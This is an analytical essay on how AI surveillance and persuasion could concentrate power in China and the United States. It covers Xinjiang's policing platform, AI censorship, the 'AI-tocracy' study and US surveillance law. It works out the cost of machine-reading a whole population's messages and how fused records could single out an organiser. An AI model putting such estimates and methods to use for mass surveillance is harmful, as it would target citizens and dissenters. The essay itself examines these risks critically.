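# How AI surveillance and persuasion could change the balance of power between China and the United States

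## What is being compared, and how does AI come into it?

The balance of power between two states is their relative ability to get their way against each other by military, economic, technological and political means. Between China and the United States, it depends partly on things analysts can count, such as ships, factories and computer chips, and partly on how the two governments work at home. A government that cannot raise money, find out what is going on or rely on its officials to follow orders will also struggle to get its way abroad.

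Power becomes more concentrated within a country when its ruler needs the consent or cooperation of fewer people. This does not necessarily make the country more powerful relative to others. A leader who no longer has to bargain with generals and provincial governors may act faster abroad, or may make worse mistakes because nobody is left to object.

Artificial intelligence affects both, and the less familiar way it does so is by changing domestic government. Much of the work of governing is reading, listening and writing. Language models, the kind of AI that reads and produces text, now do much of this work cheaply. If a ruler can have machines do it, fewer people are in a position to refuse him.

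### Who commands what

China is a party-state, in which the Communist Party and the government form one structure and party bodies direct state bodies. In *Shooting the Suns*, an essay on China and the future of AI, Bequelin (2026) notes that the constitution rules out any political challenge to the Party's monopoly on power. He writes that personal freedom grew enormously along with the private economy, but that the authorities kept strict control of the media, universities and online speech, and have consistently refused to allow independent organising. The United States divides authority among the president, Congress and the courts, and between the federal government and fifty states, and it holds regular elections for most of its top offices.

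| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Army | The army belongs to the Party. The Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, commands it. | The president commands. Congress votes the money and the Senate confirms senior officers. Governors command the National Guard unless the president calls it into federal service. |
| Police | A national ministry leads the police. Local bureaus answer both to it and to local party committees. | Thousands of separate forces answer to cities, counties and states. The president directs federal agencies such as the FBI. |
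| Courts | Party commissions supervise the judges, who cannot strike down a law. | Federal judges serve for life and can strike down laws and presidential orders, but rely on the executive to carry out their rulings. |
| Media | Party propaganda offices and the internet regulator instruct and censor. | Private owners decide what to publish. The First Amendment forbids most censorship. |
| AI companies | Most are private, but need the regulator's clearance before they offer a chatbot to the public. | All the leading ones are private. Government influence comes through contracts, export rules and regulation. |

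These are the formal lines of authority, but practice is less orderly in both countries. Chinese ministries and provinces compete with one another, and an American president whose party controls Congress meets less resistance than the constitution's design suggests.

### Why rulers need helpers

Every ruler needs other people's support, and political science has a standard way to describe how many supporters he needs. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2020), in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, distinguish two groups. The selectorate is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the smallest set of people whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In the United States, the selectorate is roughly the electorate, and the winning coalition is the tens of millions of voters needed to elect a president.

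The size of a leader's coalition affects how he spends money to stay in office. Suppose he has a billion dollars. With a thousand supporters, he can give each a million dollars, so bribery works well. With fifty million, he can give each only twenty dollars, and he does better to spend the money on roads or schools that all of them use. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argue that this is why leaders with larger coalitions put more weight on effective public policy. Supporters are also more loyal when the coalition is small relative to the selectorate, because they know the leader can easily replace any one of them.

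Applying the idea to China is harder. The coalition could be the handful of men on the Politburo Standing Committee, the two hundred or so full members of the Central Committee, or those plus the army command. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, a critical assessment of the theory, doubts that the two concepts are much use in authoritarian systems where formal rules for changing leaders are absent or do not matter. That objection seems right about measurement, since nobody can reliably estimate the size of China's winning coalition. But the concept still helps in asking whose defection would bring a leader down, and whether AI makes that list shorter.

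The theory also covers only a ruler's supporters and leaves out the workers a government needs, a gap that matters a good deal for AI. A typist in a secret police office belongs to no winning coalition because the ruler can do without her, but he can't do without all the typists, or all the riot police, at once. In October 1989, the East German security forces let some 70,000 people march through Leipzig without opening fire, and within weeks the Berlin Wall was open.

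AI would affect the leader's coalition indirectly, by first replacing the people its members command. A general or a security minister has leverage over the leader largely because thousands of people obey his orders. If machines do their work, he has less to bargain with, and the leader may be able to drop him. This is an inference about how power works, which no one has yet measured. An obvious objection is that machines need chips, electricity and engineers, so the leader would come to depend on whoever supplies them. The coalition might then have different members but be no smaller.

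On that view, the number of suppliers matters. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) in the United States, against a changing group of dozens in China. Gul is writing about competition, but the difference also matters for control. An American president who wanted the best models for some illegitimate purpose would have only a few companies to win over, and any of them could seriously hinder the effort by refusing. A Chinese leader could more easily replace a reluctant company with another. *Is AI Good for Democracy?*, from Schneier on Security, raises a different concern about the United States, that the AI industry's lobbying interests are starting to determine what the government uses its power for.

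### What reading everyone would cost

Surveillance and persuasion have traditionally needed people in four jobs. Listeners record what people say, and analysts work out who matters and what their words mean. Censors remove material the ruler wants hidden, and propagandists write material he wants seen. A language model with speech recognition can do each job adequately, at any hour and in many languages, and it has no family ties to the people it reports on.

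The cost of using AI to read a whole population's communications is easy to estimate. Models process text in tokens, which are pieces of words, and 10,000 tokens is around 7,500 English words, or 25 pages. If each person's messages, posts and transcribed calls came to 10,000 tokens a day, the total for 330 million people, about the population of the United States, would be 3.3 trillion tokens a day. At $0.10 per million tokens, reading them would cost $330,000 a day, or about $120 million a year. For China's 1.4 billion people, it would cost $1.4 million a day.

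Ten cents per million tokens was an ordinary list price for a small model in 2025. Google charged that for text input to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and OpenAI charged half as much for GPT-5 nano, which would lower the daily bill to $165,000. Prices change often, but the bill is proportional to the price. At $5 per million tokens, fifty times the starting assumption, it would be $16.5 million a day, or $6 billion a year, which either government could pay. A short written note on each person, say 100 tokens, would add only one percent to the volume, though companies charge several times more for text a model writes than for text it reads.

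The volume is also within reach. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, report that Fireworks alone, a company that runs models for other businesses, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day. Reading the communications of everyone in America would take about a twelfth of that, though each token takes more computing on a large model than on a small one.

The East German Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, is the usual benchmark for a society under surveillance. By 1988, according to BStU, the agency that kept its files, the Stasi had more than 91,000 full-time employees and 189,000 informers, officially called unofficial collaborators. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) gives the same number of informers for 1989, up from an earlier estimate of 174,000. In a country of 16 million, that is one employee or informer for every 57 people. At the same density, a country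 of 330 million would need 1.9 million employees and 3.9 million informers. The $120 million a year that pays for the machine reading would employ about 1,200 people at $100,000 each.

Even those 1.9 million officers could not have read 7,500 words a day for each of 330 million people. At 250 words a minute, that is half an hour of reading per person, which would take more than 20 million full-time readers. The Stasi had to choose whom to watch, but a government with cheap AI models can watch everyone and decide afterwards whom to focus on. This seems a larger change than the saving in wages.

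But the calculation covers only reading. It leaves out collecting the data, which was the job of most of the informers and now depends on phones, cameras and the companies that hold the records. It also leaves out acting on what the model finds. If the model wrongly flagged one person in a thousand, it would produce 330,000 false leads a day, and someone would have to check them, knock on doors and make arrests. People may also stop saying what they think once they know a machine is reading, a problem that scholars call the dictator's dilemma.

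Citizens can buy AI labour too. Schneier on Security describes an arms race in American public life, in which people already use AI to write to their representatives and regulators, and congressional staff use it to handle constituents' email. By one 2025 estimate, a fifth of public submissions to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau involved AI assistance. According to the essay, any one side's advantage is likely to be temporary. That is plausible for letters to a regulator, where both sides have the same tools and access. It is less plausible for surveillance, because AI does not give citizens access to the police's messages.

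### How far apart the two countries are in AI

American companies lead in AI capability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single capability index. Every model at the top of that index since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the lag at six and a half months in late 2026.

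People often confuse this comparison with one between open-weight and closed models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run and alter it. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed models on Epoch AI's index. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, but the Chinese company Alibaba keeps some of its models closed, and the American companies Google and OpenAI have published the weights of some of theirs.

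Government testers find a somewhat longer lag. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind. CAISI later judged GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), to be about level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025. Z.ai had claimed that the model's coding ability fell between that of two much newer American models, which is a reason to treat developers' own figures with caution.

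China's best models can be half a year behind the best American ones and still score within a few percent of them. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford's AI Index put the two countries' top models 2.7 percent apart. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) cited a Bloomberg Intelligence figure of 3 percent in October, based on scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on the LiveBench benchmark. When the best models all score near the top of a test, a few points may be all that separates one generation from the next.

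By late November it was harder to tell whether the gap was narrowing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the leading American model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the leading Chinese one 47, and suggested that the lag could stretch to nine months. It attributed this to tighter US rules on renting advanced chips in Asian data centres to Chinese firms, and to American companies' stronger defences against distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers. Both matter because China has much less computing power. 80,000 Hours puts the US total at roughly 16 times China's and cites an estimate that this difference alone would put China 13 months behind, with distillation closing about half of the distance. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also attributes much of China's apparent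 progress to capabilities taken from American models, though several leading Chinese labs deny this.

So "four to nine months, most likely six or seven" is a fair summary, but CAISI compares publicly released models, so it leaves out whatever American or Chinese companies hold back. Averages also hide wide differences between tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that in early tests Kimi K3, a strong Chinese model, completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. In another test, Kimi K3 did not gain full control of the target program in any of 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in an average of 20.

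A lag in months also doesn't measure how many copies of a model a country can run, or how well its offices and police forces use them. People often point to supposed Chinese advantages here, but Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, is sceptical of most of them. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but lacks the chips to use it for computing. She argues that surveillance records do little for frontier models, because raw data is hard to turn into the specialised material that now drives progress.

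The six-month lag hardly matters for control at home, because small, cheap models can sort messages by topic and tone, and both countries have had such models for years. The lag could matter a great deal in a cyber conflict between the two countries.

### Level, change and reversibility

People arguing about AI and political power tend to conflate three questions: how concentrated power is now, how much more concentrated AI would make it, and whether anyone could undo the result.

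The current level of concentration is the easiest to judge. Power is more concentrated in China than in the United States on any reading of who commands the army, the courts and the press. But that difference doesn't show how much AI could change either country, so it doesn't follow that AI matters less for China because it is already authoritarian, or that America is safe because it has elections. Suppose one ruler needs 500 people to hold power and AI brings that down to 300, while another needs 50,000 and AI brings that down to 5,000. Power is still more concentrated in the first country, but the second has changed far more. The second country could also change less, if the many people there with a veto use it to keep AI away from those who would abuse it.

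How easily a concentration of power can be reversed depends on whether the people who lost their say still have something the ruler needs. Elections, courts, term limits and a free press give them formal ways to reverse it. Strikes and refusals to cooperate give them informal ones, which East Germans relied on in 1989. Bequelin finds little in Chinese society of the organised counterweight that the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson think a strong state requires, so a further concentration of power there might be small but still very hard to undo. In the United States, a large change might last only until the next election, unless those who gained from it used AI to keep power regardless of the result, which is what people who warn of AI-enabled coups fear.

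The evidence is strongest for the level and weakest for reversibility. Researchers can observe the level today, and they can see early signs of change in police contracts and persuasion experiments. They can observe reversibility only when somebody tries to reverse a change, and no country has yet had to take power back from a government that relied on AI in place of people.

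## How does AI surveillance work in China, and does it reduce unrest?

Surveillance prevents a protest only if someone acts on what it finds. In China, data from cameras, phones and online accounts goes through several steps before that happens, and some of these steps are much more automated than others.

| Step | What machines do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Record faces, nearby phones, messages and posts | Inspect phones, staff checkpoints, question residents at home |
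| Identification | Match a face to an identity photo, or a phone to its registered owner | Sort out masked faces, borrowed documents and unregistered phones |
| Data fusion | Join the records into one profile | Type in what they learn on visits, correct mistakes |
| Risk alert | Compare each profile with a list of suspicious types | Write the list, decide which alerts to pursue |
| Visit | Send the assignment to an officer's phone | Go to the door, ask questions, detain or let go |

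The visitor may be a police officer or a neighbourhood grid worker, a local staff member who monitors a few hundred households and reports disputes and strangers.

The best-documented version of this chain is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang, the north-western region where, according to Human Rights Watch (2019), the government has subjected 13 million Turkic Muslims to heightened repression. The group reverse-engineered the app that officials use to connect to the platform to learn what information it collects and whom it singles out. Xinjiang is the extreme case and does not represent daily life in Shanghai, but it shows how the system works when the authorities use every part of it.

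Even collecting the data takes a lot of labour there. Police search phones, run checkpoints and regularly visit homes. EFF, an American digital-rights group, also describes facial-recognition cameras in front of schools, markets and homes in the city of Kashgar, and Wi-Fi sniffers that log nearby phones. The platform then compares its data on each person with 36 "person types" that officials have chosen to watch more closely, the South China Morning Post reported. A match triggers an alert, and the police may receive an "investigative mission".

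AI has probably changed identification more than any other part of surveillance. An officer who wants to name a stranger in ordinary camera footage has to show the picture around, whereas facial recognition can supply the name in seconds. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that research by China's police and military was much more active in computer vision, the field that includes facial recognition, than in language processing.

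Chinese authorities are beginning to use language models in the later steps. *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* (Lopez and Ottinger, 2026) cites an Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) finding that the city of Hangzhou added the language model DeepSeek-R1 to its "City Brain" data system in February 2025. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, reports that Chinese police are exploring DeepSeek for surveillance, data analysis and writing reports. Writing reports takes up much of a police officer's day.

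China has no single national score that rates each citizen's social credit, although all this data fusion has encouraged the belief that it does. "Social credit" is a loose collection of records and blacklists that different agencies keep for different purposes, and much of it concerns companies. The list that affects individuals most is the courts' register of people who have not paid what a judgment requires. Being on it can stop someone from buying plane or high-speed rail tickets. Some cities have tried points schemes for residents, mostly with modest rewards. Sesame Credit, which foreigners often mistake for the government's score, is a commercial product of the payments company Ant Group. Police databases like the one in Xinjiang are separate from social credit, and it is far more dangerous to appear in one.

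### False alarms

A very accurate detector can still be wrong about most of the people it flags if the people it is meant to find are rare. Suppose that 1 million of a country's 1 billion adults organise protests, and that a detector catches 99 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It catches 990,000 organisers, but it also flags 9.99 million of the other 999 million adults. Only about 9 percent of the roughly 11 million people flagged to the police are organisers.

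Data fusion can help with this. If the police ran those 11 million people through a second detector that was just as accurate and entirely independent of the first, about 980,000 organisers and 100,000 others would remain, so 91 percent of those still flagged would be organisers. But mistakes in one set of records tend to turn up in the others. A man who uses his brother's phone, for example, will have odd call, location and payment records, all for the same innocent reason.

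A government can also decide to tolerate false alarms. The Autonomous Regional Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017), a leaked document, reports that the platform flagged 24,412 people in four prefectures of southern Xinjiang as suspicious between 19 and 25 June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the official name for the internment camps, and put 706 in criminal detention. They placed another 2,096 under preventive surveillance and listed 5,508 as people they could not detain for the time being.

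ICIJ, the journalists' network that coordinated publication of the leak, says that linguists and Xinjiang specialists who reviewed the documents were confident they were authentic, and that former detainees corroborated their contents. The Chinese embassy in London called the documents "pure fabrication" and said there were no detention camps in Xinjiang.

Officials locked up about two-thirds of the 24,412 people the platform flagged. No independent court tested whether they were dangerous, so nobody can calculate the platform's error rate. But if the platform had been as accurate as the imaginary detector, and real organisers just as rare, only about 2,200 of the people flagged would have been organisers, less than a seventh of the number officials locked up.

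The bulletin also lists why checks failed. People had moved away, their phones were in someone else's name, or they were using another person's identity papers. Some had died, and other people were still using their documents. Public officials and university students were "difficult to handle", and some people were impossible to trace. Any large database has such faults, but the Autonomous Regional Party Committee treated them as signs of danger, describing people who were hard to check as "risks within risks". It ordered police, village organisations, visiting teams and groups of ten households to investigate in person and enter their findings into the platform. Bad data therefore led to more investigation and more suspicion. Officials could expect more trouble for releasing the wrong person than for detaining one, so they had a strong reason to detain people when in doubt.

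### Why censors still need people

Online, the last step can be quick and invisible. In September 2025 a microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law 2026) describes a user of the messaging app WeChat who joked about it to a colleague. The message stayed on the sender's desktop, vanished from his phone and never reached the colleague. Human censors could not have read every private message fast enough to do this.

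But human reviewers still judge the ambiguous cases after AI does the first scan, according to Law, a Hong Kong activist and former legislator. He attributes this to a shortage of examples. A model learns to recognise forbidden speech from samples of it, and the more people a government frightens into silence or code words, the fewer samples there are. Foreign social media can provide only some of the missing examples, because its users don't use the same puns and homophones.

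This argument seems sound for older systems that learn from labelled examples. It is weaker for large language models, which are trained on so much text that they can often interpret an unfamiliar pun from its context. Law also clearly wants to find grounds for hope. Still, a model's training data is very unlikely to include a code word that people invented this morning, and someone has to decide whether the word expresses dissent or is just a joke.

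AI surveillance is harder in minority languages. The Ethnic Unity Law, which came into force in July 2026, requires online platforms to delete, record and report material that undermines "ethnic unity", and local governments to improve their early warning of ethnic "risks". Lopez and Ottinger point out that the duty to delete is largely an old one, but they argue that only AI can enforce a law this broad at the scale it needs. Yet the Chinese models tested for their essay wrote hate speech on request in Kazakh and Mongolian. They find that the state has made progress in building minority-language data for enforcement, but that the data isn't reaching the commercial models people use.

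The tests are only indirect evidence about censorship, because refusing to write hate speech is a different task from spotting it in other people's messages. The security services may also have better tools than the public does. Korea JoongAng Daily (2025) reported ASPI's finding that the government is developing language-model systems to analyse public opinion in Korean, Uyghur, Tibetan and Mongolian, across text, video and audio. For now, China's commercial models handle the languages of some of the groups that most worry the state badly, so watching those groups closely still requires Kazakh or Mongolian speakers who will inform on their neighbours.

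### How much depends on police and informers

In *Piercing the Veil of Secrecy*, the political scientist Minxin Pei (2024) thinks that foreign accounts of Chinese surveillance pay too much attention to the technology. Cameras and procurement records are easy to find, while the secret police are hard to observe. He points out that people can defeat expensive equipment by wearing a mask and a hood, switching off a phone or wrapping it in foil, or turning up the television while they talk. The party-state fills these gaps with police officers and informers.

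China has surprisingly few specialised political police. Pei estimates 60,000 to 100,000 officers nationwide, or one for every 14,000 to 23,000 people, compared with one full-time Stasi employee for every 165 East Germans. They cope by leaving routine surveillance to ordinary police stations and recruiting informers. In 2005 the political police of a single district in Daqing, an oil city in the north-east, recruited 225 secret agents and 573 "information liaison personnel". In 2008 the police in Miyi, a county in Sichuan, credited informers with early warning of a teachers' strike and of a plan to block a construction site.

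Pei's evidence has limits. He relies on local yearbooks, police histories and textbooks, and most of his examples date from the 1990s to the mid-2010s. His national estimate assumes that political police make up 3 to 5 percent of the force, based on figures from a few places, such as 2.4 percent in one city in 1993 and 5.7 percent in one district in 2012. We would also expect a small political police force if technology let each officer watch more people, so the low number isn't conclusive on its own.

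Some of the informers' work has also become easier to automate. The Miyi teachers were organising their strike over the internet, and a language model could now detect that directly and at little cost. But Pei seems right that human informers are hard to replace when neighbours make plans over dinner, and nobody has yet found a machine that can persuade people in person to stay at home.

It's also unclear whether AI has saved the government any money. Law cites an estimate by a Taiwanese defence institute that China spent 1.33 trillion yuan on "stability maintenance" in 2019, more than its official military budget of 1.19 trillion.

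### What "AI-tocracy" found

The best attempt to measure whether surveillance AI reduces unrest is *AI-tocracy*, by the economists Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023). They took 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports around the world. They also searched 2,997,105 government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019 for those with facial-recognition companies, and found 28,023 for police and other public security work. In one of these contracts, from August 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

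The first question is whether unrest leads the police to buy AI. In a prefecture (the level of government below the province), public security agencies bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition after a quarter in which unrest was one standard deviation higher. Most of the increase came in the quarter after the unrest, with only a slight rise before it. The agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras.

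But something else, such as rapid economic growth, could cause both unrest and spending. To address this, Beraja and colleagues combined 18 weather variables with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day, and used a statistical procedure to select the combinations that best predicted local unrest. A thunderstorm can keep people off the streets, but it doesn't in itself give police a reason to buy software. Purchases still rose after unrest that the weather helped to explain, so unrest was probably the cause. The increase was around 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations, larger than in the simple comparison.

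It was harder to find out whether AI then reduces unrest. Police buy AI where unrest is common, so a simple comparison could make it look as though AI causes protests. The economists instead asked whether the same protest-friendly weather produces less unrest in places where the police already own more AI. In simplified form, they estimated:

*unrest = a × AI + b × weather + c × (weather × AI)*

Here "weather" is the amount of unrest predicted from the weather, and "AI" is the amount of AI the police had bought by the previous quarter. With *b* at about 0.92 and *c* at about −0.23, protest-friendly weather raises unrest by 0.92 standard deviations in a prefecture with an average stock of AI, and by 0.69 in one whose stock is one standard deviation higher. The study's main result is that this additional AI cut the effect of the weather by a quarter. Where police had bought both AI and cameras,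 the effect fell by more than half. Cameras alone made no detectable difference, which suggests that recognising people matters more than filming them.

Two further checks support this reading. AI bought for other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no statistically clear effect on unrest. If the link arose only because well-run local governments buy more technology and also have calmer citizens, those purchases should have been associated with less unrest too. Past unrest also did not change how a prefecture responded to the weather.

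The result concerns only unrest that varies with the weather, so it doesn't mean that AI stopped a quarter of China's protests. The basic estimate for AI alone is on the edge of statistical significance, though the evidence is stronger in some other versions. Martin Beraja told Dizikes (2023), in *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, that the result "suggests that the technology is effective in chilling unrest", and that cautious wording roughly fits the evidence. The economists say they don't think China's stability rests mainly on AI.

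They also found that police departments hired fewer officers in the year after buying AI, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks. This somewhat qualifies Pei's argument, since machines seem to be replacing some patrol officers, though they may not be replacing informers.

### Does repression help the companies?

The study also examines how police contracts affect the companies that win them. Companies whose first government contract came from public security agencies in a place with recent unrest produced about 10 more software products over the following two years, an increase of 49 percent. About five of the ten were clearly for commercial customers and three or four for government. These companies had not been growing unusually fast beforehand. They also became more likely to start selling abroad.

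The likely explanation is that the police supply both money and data. A company that trains its software on police video can use what it learns to build a product for shops. The economists use the term "AI-tocracy" for a loop in which unrest leads to police contracts, the contracts improve the technology, and the technology helps keep the rulers in power.

Companies that win politically sensitive contracts may simply be better connected. To check, Beraja and colleagues compared them with companies whose first contracts came from other government bodies in the same restless places. The police contractors still produced about ten more products in the basic comparison. The advantage fell to about four and was no longer statistically significant in one version that accounted for company and contract size, but it held up in most of the others.

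The loop is plausible for facial recognition, because the police own the data that developers need. It may not work for frontier models. Surveillance records are of little use for those models, as Qian points out, and the study counted software registrations, which include many modest products. A police contract may improve a company's facial recognition without bringing China closer to the best American language models.

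### What the numbers may miss

The unrest data come from news reports, and only about a quarter of the events in an average prefecture are protests. The rest are demands, such as calls for a change of policy, and threats, such as a threatened boycott. If police who buy better technology also get better at keeping incidents out of the news, recorded unrest would fall even if actual unrest didn't. The economists reply that censors have generally left reports of small local disputes alone, that their counts are close to those from Radio Free Asia, and that the results are similar for protests, demands and threats taken separately. This reply is fairly convincing for the 2010s, but it would be less so for a later period if censors became stricter about local news.

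Surveillance may also push protests elsewhere. Suppose two neighbouring prefectures each have ten protests a year. One buys facial recognition, and two of its protests move next door. It now has eight protests and its neighbour has twelve, so it looks much calmer, but the national total is still twenty. The study's main estimates compare prefectures with each other, so they can't distinguish a protest that never happened from one that took place somewhere else. This matters more for protests by political activists, who can travel, than for disputes over unpaid wages or seized land, which people can't easily take to another city.

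The dates are a third limitation. The data on contracts end in 2019 and the data on unrest in 2020, so the study covers facial recognition before the pandemic and before capable language models. Today's systems can analyze text as well as images, which may make them more effective, but the study did not test them.

### The protests of November 2022

The strongest evidence that surveillance has not ended protest in China comes from November 2022, two years after the data end. On 24 November, a fire in an apartment block killed ten people in Ürümqi, the capital of Xinjiang, and many Chinese believed that Covid lockdown measures had trapped them. Within days, people were protesting in Ürümqi, Shanghai, Beijing and other cities, and on many university campuses. Some in Shanghai called for Xi to step down. Many held up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no words to search for. Law takes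 this as a sign that the government can be slow to respond to a form of dissent it has not seen before. Pei notes that some protesters also wore masks and hoods. Masks attracted no attention during the pandemic.

The crowds gathered even though the authorities had rarely known more about where people were. Health-code apps had been checking people's movements for more than two years, and Ürümqi was in the most heavily watched region of the country. A system designed to find organisers and known troublemakers has little to detect when large numbers of people with clean records get angry about the same thing in the same week.

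Surveillance seems to have worked better afterwards. Participants described calls and visits from police who had worked out that their phones had been near a protest, and police detained some participants. The street protests faded within days and left no lasting organisation. But on 7 December the government dropped most of its Covid restrictions, which removed the main grievance. Nobody can say how much of the calm was due to fear and how much to people having largely got what they wanted.

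These protests are compatible with the findings of *AI-tocracy*. The most reasonable reading of the evidence from both may be that AI surveillance makes ordinary local unrest less common but can still fail to prevent rare nationwide protests. That would give the Party only limited security, since it has the most reason to fear nationwide unrest.

Language models might have given officials an earlier warning in 2022, because they could have detected the change of mood in private chats within hours of the fire. Officials would still have had to decide what to do about large numbers of people with no record of dissent, and find enough police to do it.

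## How far can the US government use AI to watch people in the United States?

Most kinds of records that Chinese police combine also exist in the United States, but no single authority holds them all. Phone companies, data brokers, federal agencies and thousands of local police forces each have some, and different laws govern each collection. No public evidence shows that the US government has joined them into a profile of every resident. This is partly because of legal limits and partly because, until recently, nobody could have read all the records.

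### What the law protects and what it leaves out

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and police usually need a judge's warrant to search someone. For decades, courts held that people lose this protection for information they give to a company, such as the phone numbers they dial. The Supreme Court made an exception in Carpenter v. United States (2018), where investigators had obtained 127 days of records of the cell towers a suspect's phone had used. According to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), police conduct a search when they get days or months of such records from a phone company.

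The Court went further in Chatrie v. United States, decided on 29 June 2026. After a robbery at a Virginia credit union, police had used a warrant to ask Google which phones were nearby at the time. The Court ruled that this was a search, even though police asked for only two hours of data (ZwillGen, *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches*, 2026). It left lower courts to decide whether the warrant was specific enough.

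In both cases the police demanded the data, but the government can also buy it. Data brokers collect and resell personal information, including locations from phone apps, and no federal law generally requires an agency to get a warrant before buying from them. Government lawyers can argue that buying data from a willing seller isn't the same as demanding it. Their opponents can cite the Court's statement in Chatrie that a person has "a reasonable expectation of privacy in records about his cell phone's location" (quoted in Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chatrie v. United States*, 2026). It would be odd if the police could get around that expectation by paying for the records. Chatrie seems to strengthen the opponents' case, but it doesn't settle the question.

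Congress has not settled the question either. The House passed a bill in 2024 to require a warrant for such purchases, but the Senate did not pass it. Senators Ron Wyden and Dick Durbin pressed for limits again in 2026 (Mondaq, *Congress Again Approaches Deadline For Extending FISA 702 Authorities*, 2026).

Federal agencies already hold tax returns, benefit claims and immigration files. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally stops an agency from passing on a person's record without consent, but it has many exceptions. The most flexible is for a "routine use", which an agency can create by publishing a notice, as long as the use is compatible with the purpose for which the record was collected. The act protects only citizens and permanent residents. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified records with one another.

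Tax records are covered by a stricter law, which has somewhat limited how they are shared. In 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people, asked the tax authority for the addresses of 1.28 million people. It got about 47,000, or fewer than 4 percent. A federal judge ruled the transfer unlawful that November, and litigation over such sharing continued into 2026.

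Local cameras and licence-plate readers have the fewest national rules. Courts have usually not treated a single photograph of a number plate as a search, because anyone can see the plate on a public road. New Hampshire makes police delete most plate records within three minutes, while some states set no limit. The larger gap in the rules is over shared access, because companies such as Flock Safety let one police force search many other forces' cameras. In 2025, Illinois officials found that a federal border agency had been able to search the state's plate data, although Illinois law restricts the use of that data for immigration enforcement.

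Courts may eventually treat a dense camera network like a phone's location history. In 2021 a federal appeals court relied on Carpenter to rule against Baltimore's use of aircraft to photograph people's movements across most of the city. But plate readers record a car only when it passes one, and judges could reasonably disagree about how many cameras a network needs before compiling their records counts as a search.

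### Section 702 after its lapse

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies make American phone and internet companies hand over the communications of foreigners believed to be abroad. A special court approves the programme once a year, but the agencies don't need a warrant for each target. If an American communicates with a target, the agencies collect the American's side of the conversation too (Grayer, 2026, *FISA*). The FBI can then search the collection for an American's messages without a warrant.

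The law lapsed on 12 June 2026, but the surveillance continued. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that the court had approved a new one-year certification in March, and collection can continue until it expires. The Brennan Center, an advocacy group, calculates that it will expire on 17 March 2027. In November the Attorney General and the heads of the intelligence agencies asked Congress to restore the law, and some members hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to include it.

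The agencies had 349,823 targets in 2025. The FBI's searches for Americans' data fell 94 percent, from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, after the bureau tightened its internal rules and Congress wrote the bureau's approval procedures into law. The 2025 figure was 34 percent higher than the 2024 figure of 5,518, which the intelligence director's report called a slight increase. The government says more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from the programme.

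EFF and more than 25 other groups want Congress to require a court order before officials search for Americans' private messages. An opinion piece, Homeland Security News Wire's *FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday* (2026), says that older parts of FISA did not lapse, so the government can still ask a court for an individual order against an urgent target. Individual orders are a good substitute when investigators already have a suspect, but a weaker one when they are trying to identify suspects, which is part of what Section 702 is for.

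### Why AI matters without any new data

The FBI's figures show how often staff search for a particular American. But a language model could read every message in the collection and summarise the interesting ones, and an analyst might then learn about an American whose name nobody had entered. It's unclear whether government lawyers would count that as a search for her data. Cost would not prevent the government from using a model this way. At the price and daily volume per person assumed earlier for the whole population, a small model could read everything from the 349,823 targets for about $350 a day.

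The same applies to records that the government may lawfully hold but has never had the staff to read. The Supreme Court recognised part of this problem in a 1989 case about FBI criminal records. The facts in those records were often public but scattered across courthouses around the country, and the Court thought a computerised summary threatened privacy in a way that the scattered files did not. It called the protection that came from this scattering "practical obscurity". No law had created that protection, so AI can remove it without anyone breaking or changing a law.

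Suppose a plate reader records a woman's car near a union hall on three Tuesday evenings. A data broker's file, without names, shows a phone that spends every night at her address and was inside the hall on those evenings. A tax record shows where she works. Each record reveals little alone, but together they suggest that she is organising her colleagues. A detective might have needed days to work this out and would have tried only if she were already a suspect, whereas software could do it for everyone who parked nearby.

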